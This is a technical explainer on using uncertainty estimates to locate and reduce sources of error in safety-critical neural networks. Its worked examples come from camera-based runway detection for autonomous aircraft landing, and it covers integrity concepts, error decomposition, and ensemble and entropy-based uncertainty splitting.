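# Using uncertainty estimates to reduce the sources of error in safety-critical neural networks

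## Error, uncertainty and integrity in a neural network

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the position of an object in that image, using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers collect examples with the correct answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit those answers, so nobody writes down the rule that links input to output. Networks built this way recognise objects in images far better than older techniques, so makers of cars and aircraft want them in safety-critical systems, where a mistake can kill, but their mistakes are hard to foresee. Many networks can accompany each output with an estimate of how uncertain it is. Some engineers hope to use that estimate to find the cause of the uncertainty and remove it, so that the system deserves more trust.

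### A camera that finds the runway

Landing an aircraft by camera is one application where that hope matters. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* points out, on behalf of Airbus, that an aircraft meant to land itself almost anywhere cannot depend on every airport having navigation equipment. A camera and a neural network could replace that equipment. In flight tests from a joint project of the US Federal Aviation Administration and Daedalean, such a system identified both runways from its training data and new ones (AVweb, 2022).

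A network first finds the runway in the image. A further step marks known points, such as the runway's four corners, and geometry then gives the aircraft's position and orientation, or pose, which feeds the guidance. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a dataset of runway images, reports that recent systems cover a large part of this process. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) warns that an error at the first stage carries into the later ones and could compromise the entire landing guidance.

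Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specify the conditions in which their runway detector must work, which engineers call its operational design domain. The runway has its usual markings and is fully visible, the day is clear, and the aircraft is inside a cone of approach paths to exactly one runway, between 3 nautical miles and about 150 metres away. The team trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on images of 79 others. They count an image as a mistake if the network misses the runway (a false negative) or draws a box that matches no runway (a false positive). The matching rule is strict, requiring the area shared by the drawn and true boxes to be at least 70 per cent of the total area they cover.

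### Why a network can be wrong and confident

During training, the network processes a labelled image, a formula called the loss function measures how far the output is from the label, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. After many passes through the images, the outputs mostly match the labels. But the labelled images are the only description of the task that the network receives. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, treat them as interpolation points, which specify the right output only at those points. The outputs in between depend on whatever curve training produces. Training can even settle on parameters that give the wrong output for some of the training images.

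The points are also very sparse. In *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues consider an image of only 512 by 512 pixels, each with 2^24 possible colours. The number of possible images of that size has about 1.9 million digits.

This would matter less if the network's confidence fell whenever an image left familiar ground. Often it does not, and part of the reason lies in the training. Take a network that sorts strips of tarmac into runways and highways. It computes a score s for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the so-called softmax function:

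p(runway) = exp(s_runway) / (exp(s_runway) + exp(s_highway))

The label on a training image of a runway gives "runway" a probability of 1. The softmax formula only approaches 1 as the gap between the scores grows without limit, so training keeps widening the gap, even though a gap of 5 already gives 99.3 per cent. Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, trace the overconfidence of such networks to these all-or-nothing labels. The formula's probabilities also add up to 1 over the listed classes. If the only classes are runway and highway, a picture of a canal must be split between them, and the split can be 99 to 1. Forsberg and colleagues name mistaking a highway for a runway as a danger in camera-guided approaches, and they regard a confident wrong answer as the most critical outcome for safety.

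### Error, uncertainty and calibration

An error is a difference between the network's output and the correct answer. Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge of the correct answer, which engineers express, where they can, as a probability distribution over the possible answers. Uncertainty estimates are appealing mainly because they are available for every image in flight, when nobody has the correct answer needed to measure an error.

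*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that predicts the position of each runway corner along with a standard deviation, which indicates roughly how large the error is likely to be. These estimates are useful only if the network is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 90 per cent of its 90 per cent ranges should contain the true corner. A network can be calibrated and still uninformative. If the corner lies in the left half of the picture in half of all images, a network that always answers "left, 50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated but does not help a pilot locate the runway. The paper therefore also reports sharpness, which is how narrow the predicted distributions are. The standard deviations were typically about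 one pixel, which was slightly too small. Increasing them all by about 20 per cent would have calibrated the network on the validation images, which were not used for training.

That result holds for images on which the network generalises well. In one failure that Valentin and colleagues illustrate, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres nearer than it was.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

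Aleatoric uncertainty is the uncertainty about the output that would remain, given the chosen inputs, even if the true relation between input and output were known. From three miles out, the runway fills a small patch of the image and the camera sensor adds noise, so several corner positions fit the same pixels about equally well. Even a perfect network would have to spread probability over those positions.

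Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the true relation. If engineers train a detector on 22 runways and none of them is pale concrete in a desert, they cannot be sure how it will treat a runway like that. They know what they are missing, and pictures of desert runways would reduce this uncertainty.

Ontological uncertainty is not knowing that a relevant thing or situation exists, so the model does not account for it. Gansch and Adee (2023), in *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, explain it with an imaginary universe of two planets, in which Newton's laws predict the orbits. If the planets turn out to be lumpy, the predictions become inexact, which is epistemic uncertainty. If a third planet turns up, every model built for two is wrong, which is ontological uncertainty. A runway detector would face it if a film crew painted convincing runway markings on a disused road, because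 no label, class or rule provides for a fake runway. The example is imperfect, since anyone who can name the situation can add it to the list of known gaps. Gansch and Adee admit that the border between epistemic and ontological uncertainty is blurred, and they suggest surprise as a rough test. A model is incorrect, rather than just inaccurate, if events occur that it excluded, and not merely if its predictions are somewhat wrong.

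Behind each kind stand many concrete causes, from lens flare to wrong labels, and in a working system they are entangled.

### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers had terms for what goes wrong in a system long before they had to deal with neural networks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant until an input activates it.

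A batch of badly placed labels in the training data is a fault in this sense. It does no harm until the aircraft approaches a runway of the affected type. Then the network outputs a corner in the wrong place, and the landing system contains an error. If the guidance follows the wrong corner and the aircraft leaves its safe path, the landing system has failed. Whether an event is called a fault or a failure depends on which system is being described. Delivering the wrong corner is a failure of the network but a fault in the larger landing system, which may tolerate it if well designed.

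Safety is therefore a property of the whole system. Aravantinos and Schlicht say machine-learning researchers often mistakenly believe that some technique could make a network safe by itself. Engineers start with the hazards of the entire vehicle, derive safety goals from them, design an architecture that meets those goals, and only then set requirements for the network. Those requirements can change during a single landing. Forsberg and colleagues observe that false positives matter most while the aircraft is searching for the runway, because the network could mistake a highway for one. Once the runway is in sight, the network's task is to detect debris or vehicles on it, and missing them is a greater danger than a false alarm.

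The surrounding system can also make an error harmless. Valentin and colleagues pass the predicted runway corners through a consistency check borrowed from satellite navigation. When the network misplaced the far end of the runway by 184 metres, no aircraft position could have produced the four corners, so the check flagged the whole output as unreliable.

The older vocabulary does not describe uncertainty well. Engineers normally recognise a malfunction by comparing behaviour with a specification, and nobody can write a complete specification of what a runway looks like. Gansch and Adee treat uncertainty as a separate threat because a system can cause harm even when every part works as built. Dario and colleagues add that a detector can err even on images that resemble its training data and fall inside its operational design domain, and that engineers can rarely find out why.

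### Two engineering senses of integrity

Integrity is, broadly, the degree to which people can trust a system not to give a dangerously wrong output without warning. Two branches of engineering have made this precise in different ways. (Computer security has a further sense, the absence of improper alterations to data or systems, which plays no part in what follows.)

The first sense of integrity comes from safety standards. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. In an overview of IEC 61508, its publisher, IEC (2022), defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its safety functions under the stated conditions and for the stated period. The standard sets four safety integrity levels. Level 1 means reducing a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and each higher level multiplies that range by ten, up to 100,000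 at level 4. If an accident would otherwise kill one person about every ten years, a level 1 function with a factor of 80 reduces that to about once every 800 years. Each level applies to a function, such as opening a valve when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar. ISO 26262 uses the letters A to D, with D the strictest, and assigns them according to how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it.

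An integrity level also sets how rigorously developers must work, because failure rates do not account for every kind of error. Hardware fails at random, and a long test shows how often. A software bug is systematic, meaning it recurs whenever its conditions recur, and the sensible response is to fix it. For software the standards therefore prescribe procedures, such as more exhaustive code testing at level D than at level A. A neural network is software, and the same image always gives the same output, but Aravantinos and Schlicht argue that it fails much as hardware does, because moving a pedestrian slightly within an image can change the output unpredictably.

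The second sense comes from navigation and is numerical. Navipedia's *Integrity* (2011) defines integrity as a measure of the trust that users can place in the information, including the system's ability to warn them in time. The alert limit is the largest position error allowed without an alert, and the time to alert is the longest delay allowed in raising one. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the alert limit. Since nobody on board knows the actual error, the equipment computes a protection level, a bound that the error exceeds with no more than the target probability. ESA's *Aircraft integrity* (2020) illustrates this with circles around the aircraft containing every place it might be, surrounded by wider alert circles. An alarm sounds when the uncertainty grows to the wider circles.

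Suppose the alert limit is 40 metres. If the protection level is 45 metres, the system reports that it is unavailable and the pilot uses an alternative. If the protection level is 30 metres but the true error is 50 metres, the pilot is in danger and receives no warning. Navipedia calls this hazardously misleading information, and it is the navigation equivalent of a neural network giving a wrong answer with high confidence.

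Integrity requirements are much more demanding than accuracy requirements. In civil aviation, accuracy requirements typically concern 95 per cent of all errors, while integrity requirements concern between 99.999 and 99.9999999 per cent. A network that performs well on ordinary images can therefore still fail an integrity requirement because of rare large errors.

### Four means and four claims

Dependability engineers deal with faults in four ways: they prevent them, remove them, tolerate them, and forecast how many remain. Gansch and Adee apply all four to uncertainty. Prevention keeps uncertainty from arising, for example by restricting the runway detector's operational design domain to clear daylight. Removal reduces it through analysis and experiment during development, or through observation in the field after release. Tolerance equips the system to cope with the uncertainty that remains,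 using overlapping sensors or a network that outputs its own uncertainty so that the aircraft can reject a doubtful answer. Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty is left, which someone has to do before deciding whether to release the system.

They would put prevention first because it makes the other measures unnecessary. In an open environment, they expect prevention and removal to fall short, so tolerance must handle unforeseen problems. But they doubt that tolerance copes well with ontological uncertainty, because designers can build in only what they know. For this kind of uncertainty, they prefer removal through field observation.

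Using an uncertainty estimate to find and fix the cause of errors is a form of removal. Rueß and Burton's general idea is that minimising uncertainty about how a system behaves should raise confidence in its safety to a tolerable level. Aravantinos and Schlicht found the connection between uncertainty and safety "still very vague" in the literature they surveyed. The proposal consists of four claims, each of which depends on the one before.

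1. The estimate rises where the network errs. When the detector misplaces the runway, its stated uncertainty is higher than when it gets the runway right.
2. The parts of the estimate identify the source. Dividing the total into aleatoric and epistemic shares, or more finely, tells engineers whether to suspect the camera, the labels or a gap in the training images.
3. Acting on that source lowers the error. If the estimate points to desert runways, adding pictures of desert runways makes the detector more accurate on them.
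4. The lower error supports a stronger integrity claim. Engineers can then demonstrate a higher integrity level, or a smaller integrity risk, for the landing system as a whole.

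## Where a network's errors come from

Engineers can use an uncertainty estimate to find a source of error only if they know which sources exist. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi et al., 2021) describes the steps from a real-world situation to a measurement, a trained network and finally a prediction, and identifies possible sources of error at every step. The runway detector involves the same steps.

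### The camera

Valentin and colleagues list camera noise, changes in lighting and the division of the picture into pixels among the causes of misplaced runway corners. Their software also discards detail when the runway is too large for the network's input, a crop of 224 by 224 pixels from a photograph about 3,000 pixels wide. It halves the photograph's resolution until the runway fits, so an error of one pixel in the crop can be an error of two or four pixels in the original. At low altitude, even small errors in the corners can noticeably change the aircraft's calculated position.

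Other information never reaches the network. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (Bilson, Cox and colleagues, 2025) points out that inputs are typically chosen without a theory, so there is no reason to assume that they determine the answer. Picking the best available inputs does not help if the necessary one is missing. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) gives radar and lidar (ranging by laser) as examples of sensors whose absence can matter. More pictures from the same camera would not make up for a missing sensor, but *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring an additional feature can.

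### Labels and missing images

*LARD 2.0* generated pictures of real runways with mapping services and flight simulators, and used software to compute the labels from the coordinates of the runway corners. The open database that supplied the coordinates was usually wrong by a few metres, which is enough to make a label unusable, and by more where someone had repainted the markings. *LARD 2.0* therefore recalculated the corners for each source of images. People labelled the stripes at the start of the runway in 500 pictures, a neural network learned to find the stripes in the rest, and a geometric calculation converted its output into coordinates. The new labels are more accurate, but they depend on another network, and any mistakes it makes become errors in the labels.

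Random labelling errors do not simply cancel out. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patch of the image shows a runway, Gruber and colleagues show that a network trained on faulty labels learns

P(label is yes) = P(truth is yes) + P(false yes) − P(false no)

where all the probabilities are for a given input. Suppose that 90 per cent of patches with a certain blurred appearance really are runways, and that annotators get 5 per cent of all labels wrong at random. Then 4.5 per cent of the patches carry a false no and only 0.5 per cent a false yes, so the network learns a probability of 86 per cent. With equal error rates, the two terms cancel only if yes and no are equally likely. Any number of further images, labelled in the same way, would still lead to 86 per cent.

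Some images are missing. The *LARD 2.0* team planned roughly 30,000 pictures from each of five sources, 30 for each of about 980 runways. After it discarded the faulty ones, about 18,000 remained from Bing Maps and 26,000 from Flight Simulator. Some of the rejected pictures had degraded or missing runway markings, and others placed the aircraft inside a hillside. According to Gruber and colleagues, discarding examples is harmless if the chance of losing one does not depend on the correct answer once the input is known. Otherwise the network learns a relation that holds only for the examples that remain. A more basic gap is that the mapping services cannot depict cloud, so their pictures give a network no examples of a runway in cloud.

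The network also has less to learn from than the number of images suggests. *LARD 2.0* contains around 110,000 images but fewer than 1,000 runways, and the team set aside half of the airports for testing. Thirty pictures of one runway show the same tarmac and surroundings, so they teach the network less about unfamiliar runways than one picture each of thirty different runways would.

### The network and its training

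When engineers choose an architecture, they fix the model class, the set of functions that training can select from. If this set does not contain the true relation between image and answer, even the best parameters leave an error.

The network of Valentin and colleagues, for example, scores the positions in the image for each runway corner, converts the scores into weights and outputs the weighted average position. A painted line might cross the runway halfway down, in an image so unclear that the far end could equally well be at the line or further on. If both places receive the same weight, the average lies between them, where there is certainly no corner. The network can output a large standard deviation, but it cannot indicate that the corner is at one place or the other.

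A more flexible network might avoid this. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews classical theorems showing that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Those theorems do not specify how large the network must be, but later results do. In the worst case, for a function of d inputs with s bounded derivatives, the error falls roughly as n^(−s/d), where n is the number of parameters. Halving the error then takes 2^(d/s) times as many parameters, or about 1,000 times as many for d = 20 and s = 2. A colour crop of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528. Networks do far better than this on real pictures, presumably because real pictures have much more structure than the worst case, but the theorems do not guarantee the accuracy of any particular runway detector.

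Engineers commonly use regularisation, which discourages extreme parameters, to keep a network from memorising its training data. *Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, shows that regularisation can pull a network away from the true relation even if the model class includes it.

Training also involves chance. The algorithm starts from random parameters and processes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different networks. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this by training five 300-million-parameter language models for each setting. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Either kind of randomness alone produced nearly as much variation as both together, although five runs give only a rough estimate.

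The effect of chance in training can be large compared with the differences that engineers want to study. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) tested networks that recognise people by their typing rhythm. It divided the people into five groups and retrained each network three times per group on the same data. Chance in training accounted for 58 per cent of one network's variance in error rate that had seemed to come from differences between the groups, and 19 per cent of another's.

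### Changed conditions and an unclear task

A trained detector may be given images unlike those it was trained on, which is called distribution shift. In the experiments of *LARD 2.0*, a detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane performed well on other X-Plane images and poorly on images from every other source. Training on all five sources gave the best average result. Going from simulated images to real photographs is a further shift. The first LARD dataset contains real photographs, but *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* notes that they are only in the test set.

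Sometimes the correct answer for an image changes after a network is trained. Kläs (2018) reports in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* that Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017. A network trained before then could recognize a sign correctly and still give it an outdated meaning.

The remaining source of error is an incomplete definition of the task. The first LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, but airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. When several runways are in view, the task must specify which of them the detector should mark. *LARD 2.0* labels a runway if the aircraft is inside its approach cone. Different map sources place the same runway a few metres apart, so when the aircraft is near the edge of the cone, the label can depend on which source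 is used. The team therefore defined a margin around the cone and trained two detectors that differed only in their labels. One learned to mark a runway only when the aircraft was inside its cone, and the other learned to mark it when the aircraft was in the margin as well.

The team scored both detectors on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the right runways and penalises false alarms. The narrowly trained detector led by 0.70 to 0.63 when only runways inside the cone counted as correct, but trailed by 0.65 to 0.69 when runways in the margin counted too. Only the definition of a correct answer changed between the two comparisons. People had noticed the ambiguity in this case, but no labelling rule covers situations that nobody foresaw.

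### Dividing up the expected error

Several of these sources have a place in a standard formula. Let L(f) be the average loss of a function f over all the images it could meet, assuming that these come from the same distribution as the training images. Four functions matter:

- f_best is the best possible function of the chosen inputs.
- f_class is the best function in the model class.
- f_data is the function in the class that fits the training images best.
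- f_trained is the function that the training algorithm actually delivers.

The expected error of the trained network is then

L(f_trained) = L(f_best) + [L(f_class) − L(f_best)] + [L(f_data) − L(f_class)] + [L(f_trained) − L(f_data)]

The first term is the irreducible noise, which no function of these inputs can avoid. The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from restricting the choice to one model class. The second is the estimation error, which comes from fitting a finite sample instead of the whole distribution. The last is the optimisation error, which comes from an algorithm that misses the best fit. *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet) added optimisation error to what had been a trade-off between approximation and estimation errors.

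Reducing one term can increase another. A larger model class lowers the approximation error but may raise the estimation error, because the network has more ways to fit chance patterns in the training data. More data lowers the estimation error, but *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017) points out that reaching the same optimisation error will then probably take more computation. The optimisation error in this formula can be negative, because a network that fits the training images slightly worse sometimes does better on new ones. Jiao and colleagues avoid negative values by measuring the optimisation error on the training images, but this gives an upper bound on the total error instead of an exact sum.

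In this invented example, a detector's squared error in the position of a corner is 10 square pixels, of which 4 come from noise, 3 from a wrong model (approximation error), 3 from finite data (estimation error) and none from optimisation (optimisation error). The estimation error falls as 1/n, where n is the number of training images.

- With four times the data, the error is 4 + 3 + 0.75 = 7.75.
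- With sixteen times the data, it is about 7.19.
- With unlimited data, it is still 7.

A camera with half the noise would reduce the error to 8 without any more images, nearly as much as quadrupling the data would.

A 1/n decline is also optimistic for a flexible model. Jiao and colleagues give a rate for functions known only to be smooth. If the network grows with the data, the error above the noise falls roughly as n^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β measures smoothness and d is again the number of inputs. With β = 1 and d = 10, four times the data would remove only about a fifth of that error.

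In practice, engineers would see only the total of 10. By training on datasets of different sizes, they could work out that 3 of it depends on the amount of data and 7 does not. They still would not know how much of the 7 comes from noise, which calls for a better camera, and how much comes from a wrong model, which calls for a different network. Gruber and colleagues, citing a statistics textbook, note that bias and variance usually cannot be computed from real data because the true relation is unknown.

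The formula also leaves out some sources of error, because it assumes that the labels are correct, the task is well defined and the images in use resemble the training images. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) adds a separate term for distribution shift, defined as the distance between the true relations in training and in use, but says that this distance is typically unobservable.

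### Why two kinds of uncertainty are not enough

Gruber and colleagues argue that many sources of uncertainty do not belong solely to the aleatoric or the epistemic category. They start by classing noise as aleatoric and everything else as epistemic, and they measure aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the answer given the inputs.

Consider an invented example. Heat bends the mount of the aircraft's camera, so that corners appear one pixel too high on hot days and one pixel too low on cold days. Both kinds of day are equally common, and other noise has a variance of 0.5. Gruber and colleagues use a standard identity for a variable z, here the temperature, that the network does not receive:

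variance without z = average variance with z + average squared shift due to z

The total is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. If the network receives only the picture, all of the 1.5 is aleatoric, because no number of additional pictures will lower it. An engineer with a thermometer could avoid 1 of the 1.5. The same cause is therefore classified differently depending on which inputs the engineer considers.

Gruber and colleagues also reject the common argument that, because a deep network can represent practically any relation, engineers can ignore the possibility that the model is wrong. They say this holds only if all the relevant inputs are available and free of measurement error.

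A flexible network can learn the correct relation for the inputs it has and still make errors when conditions change. In the example, it would apply no correction and predict a variance of 1.5, which is perfectly calibrated over the year as long as hot and cold days remain equally common. If the aircraft then flies only in winter, every corner is off by one pixel in the same direction, but nothing in the picture indicates this, so the network's output and predicted uncertainty stay the same. Wrong labels are an even clearer example of the limits of flexibility. A perfectly flexible network would learn the false 86 per cent exactly, and Gruber and colleagues count this bias as model uncertainty that a larger sample does not reduce.

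A missing variable can also affect only the amount of noise. Suppose vibration raises the variance of the corner position from 0.2 in smooth air to 1.8 in turbulence, and the two conditions are equally common. If the pictures do not show the vibration, the network will always report a variance of 1, which overstates the uncertainty in smooth air and understates it in turbulence. Ordinary training may discard information about the noise even when it is available. Kläs gives the example of image resolution, which does not help a network recognise an object but does indicate how far to trust the result.

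### Three classes for practical use

Kläs describes a simpler classification, which Kläs and Vollmer proposed earlier. It sorts uncertainty by the circumstances in which a network is used, and each class has its own check.

Model fit covers the errors that remain when the network receives good inputs under the intended conditions. Engineers measure it as the error on a test set. Data quality covers the added uncertainty from poor inputs, such as a runway seen through a wet lens. Scope compliance is the likelihood that the network is working within the conditions for which engineers built and tested it. Software can partly check this during a flight by comparing known properties, such as the aircraft's location, with their permitted limits.

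This scheme leaves open the questions that Gruber and colleagues raise. It puts irreducible noise, a wrong model and finite data all under model fit, so it would not divide the 7 square pixels either. Its advantage is that engineers can act on it. *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023) describes software that surrounds an existing network and uses factors such as rain or darkness to group situations with similar uncertainty. The software separately estimates the probability that the network is outside its intended scope.

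However, the scheme depends heavily on the test set. If one faulty database supplied the corner coordinates for both the training and the test images, a detector could match every test label and still be wrong by several metres. This error would not show up in any of the three classes.

The table pairs each source of error with a typical sign and an action that could in principle reduce it. Some of the actions follow Haußmann and colleagues, who recommend better optimisation or several networks for errors from chance in training, more data for errors from a small sample, and a larger model class for errors from a wrong model. A sign suggests a source but does not prove it. For instance, noise and a wrong model can both leave an error that more data does not remove.

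| Source | Sign by which it shows | Action that could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Repeated pictures from the same position give scattered corners | Use a better camera or combine several pictures |
| Unmeasured variable | Errors vary with something the network does not receive, such as temperature | Measure it and add it to the inputs |
| Wrong labels | Annotators or databases disagree, or errors cluster at certain runways | Survey the corners again and correct the labels |
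| Missing data | The training set has few or no images of a permitted condition | Collect or simulate images of that condition |
| Too few examples | Error is much higher on test images than on training images, and falls as the dataset grows | Add examples, preferably of new runways |
| Model class too narrow | Error stays high on both training and test images, even with more data | Use a larger or differently structured network |
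| Randomness in training | Networks trained on the same data disagree | Improve the optimisation or average several networks |
| Distribution shift | Error rises on images from a new source or a later date | Add data from the new conditions, or restrict where the system may operate |
| Incomplete task statement | Experts disagree about the right answer, or rankings change with the labelling rule | Define the task more precisely and relabel the data |

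## How an uncertainty estimate is computed and divided

The correct answer is not available when an uncertainty estimate is computed, so each method uses a substitute for it. Some methods use additional outputs of the network, some compare the outputs of several networks, and some measure how much the image differs from the training images. The choice of method determines which kinds of uncertainty the estimate can reflect and how much computing power the aircraft must carry.

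### Estimates from a single run

The estimate that requires the least computation is the set of probabilities, one per class, that a classification network already outputs for each image. These probabilities mainly reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and according to *JUCAL* they tend to remain overconfident far from the training images.

Engineers can correct overconfidence on average with temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a constant T before the softmax formula turns them into probabilities. With T = 2, a gap of 5 between the scores for runway and highway becomes 2.5, and the probability of a runway falls from 99.3 to 92.4 per cent. But T is the same for every image, so an unfamiliar image that received more confidence than a familiar one before the correction still does afterwards.

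A network that outputs a position can also output a variance. Valentin and colleagues added one layer to their network for this purpose. One image goes in and 16 numbers come out: two coordinates for each of the four runway corners, and a standard deviation for each coordinate. The whole network ran 30 to 60 times per second on a consumer laptop. Training it requires no labels for the standard deviation. If the error is e and the network predicts a standard deviation of σ, the usual loss, apart from a constant, is

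e²/(2σ²) + ln σ

For an error of 2 pixels, the loss is 2 when σ = 1, about 1.19 when σ = 2, and about 1.51 when σ = 4. The loss is lowest when σ equals the size of the error, so the network learns how large its errors typically are on images that look alike. But on an image unlike any in the training data, the predicted σ can be as wrong as the predicted position.

Measuring the distance from the training data is a more direct way to detect unfamiliar images. Before a network produces its output, it converts the image into a list of intermediate numbers, called features. Engineers store the features of the training images, or a statistical summary of them, and software computes how far each new image's features are from the stored data. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) lists this approach as feature-space uncertainty. It requires one run of the network plus the comparison,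 which is fast if the summary is small.

The result is a distance, not a probability, so engineers have to choose the distance at which to raise an alarm. It is also a poor measure of noise, because a blurred runway can closely resemble many blurred runways in the training set. The distance also depends on the features, so it will be small if the network gives a canal almost the same features as a runway.

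### Estimates from repeated runs

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) distinguishes methods that output one set of probabilities for an image from methods that output a distribution over such sets. An ensemble is a common way to get such a distribution. Engineers train several networks for the same task, starting from different random parameters. On board, every network processes the image, and software averages the outputs and measures how much they differ. The training data closely constrain the networks' outputs on familiar images, so strong disagreement suggests that the data did not determine the answer. Engineers therefore treat this disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

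An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the training, storage and computation of a single network. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that ensembles therefore usually have only five to ten members, which gives a rather coarse picture of the plausible alternatives.

How much the networks disagree also depends on how engineers train them. Some researchers train every network on the whole dataset, while others give each one a different random sample, which makes the networks disagree more. *JUCAL* therefore calibrates an ensemble with two constants, one for the confidence of the individual networks and one for the disagreement between them. In text classification tests, five networks calibrated this way could outperform as many as fifty calibrated with ordinary temperature scaling.

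Dropout can imitate an ensemble with a single network. This training technique randomly switches off some of the network's internal units at each step. Engineers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, repeated runs on the same image give different outputs, and the spread of these outputs is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

Using dropout instead of an ensemble saves training and storage but not running time. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) used 50 runs per image for dropout and 10 networks for an ensemble. A computer doing 30 to 60 runs per second would need about 0.8 to 1.7 seconds for 50 runs in sequence. An aircraft approaching at 70 metres per second would travel roughly 60 to 120 metres in that time. A small spread between runs also doesn't guarantee that the image resembles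 the training data. Valdenegro-Toro presents a network trained on handwritten digits that gave some pictures of clothing a low uncertainty, even with dropout left on.

Gawlikowski and colleagues describe one more family of methods, test-time augmentation, in which a single network processes several altered copies of the same image.

### Current practice

For runway detection, Valentin and colleagues combine the predicted variance with their consistency check. Dario and colleagues list ensembles, dropout and conformal prediction as ways to discard uncertain outputs. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability.

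*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one test, each method could decline the images it was least certain about, and an ordinary single network was highly competitive. In another, the methods had to pick out images of kinds that were absent from the training data, and ensembles clearly beat the single network. Evidential networks, which are designed to produce a distribution over probabilities in a single run, did poorly in both tests. An engineer may therefore not need an ensemble if the main aim is to catch ordinary mistakes, but has a reason to use one if unfamiliar runways are a concern.

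Practical constraints further narrow the choice of method. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila et al., 2022) points out that if a supplier delivers a network as a sealed component, engineers can only work with its inputs and outputs. They cannot add a variance output or switch dropout back on. The paper also notes that an uncertainty estimate often has to work in a wider range of conditions than the network itself. For example, a detector approved only for clear daylight still needs an estimate that rises in fog.

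### Dividing the variance

When an ensemble predicts a position, each network m outputs a mean μ_m and a variance σ_m². The standard division is

total variance = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

The average predicted variance is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the predicted means is the epistemic part.

Suppose one network places a runway corner at pixel 100 with a variance of 1, and another places it at pixel 104 with a variance of 3. The average variance, 2, is the aleatoric part. The two positions each lie 2 pixels from their midpoint, so their variance is 4, which is the epistemic part. The total is 6. If both networks had placed the corner at pixel 102 with a variance of 6, the total would still be 6, but all of it would be aleatoric. With only one network, as in the landing system of Valentin and colleagues, engineers can calculate the aleatoric part but have no estimate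 of the epistemic part.

This division can miss some disagreements because it uses only means and variances. One network might predict one broad peak around pixel 102, while another predicts two narrow peaks at 100 and 104. If their means and variances are equal, the epistemic part is zero, even though the networks disagree about where the corner could be. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (2026) recommends also dividing the entropy, which depends on the full shape of the predictions.

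### Dividing the entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible answers. For classes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

With two classes, H is 0 bits if one class is certain and 1 bit if both are equally likely. For an ensemble, the standard division is

H(average probabilities) = average of the networks' entropies + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty, the average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. If you pick one network at random and draw a class according to its probabilities, the mutual information is how much knowing which network you picked would help you guess the class, on average. It is zero if all the networks output the same probabilities.

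The table applies the formula to two networks that each output the probability that a patch of the image shows a runway.

| Network A | Network B | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

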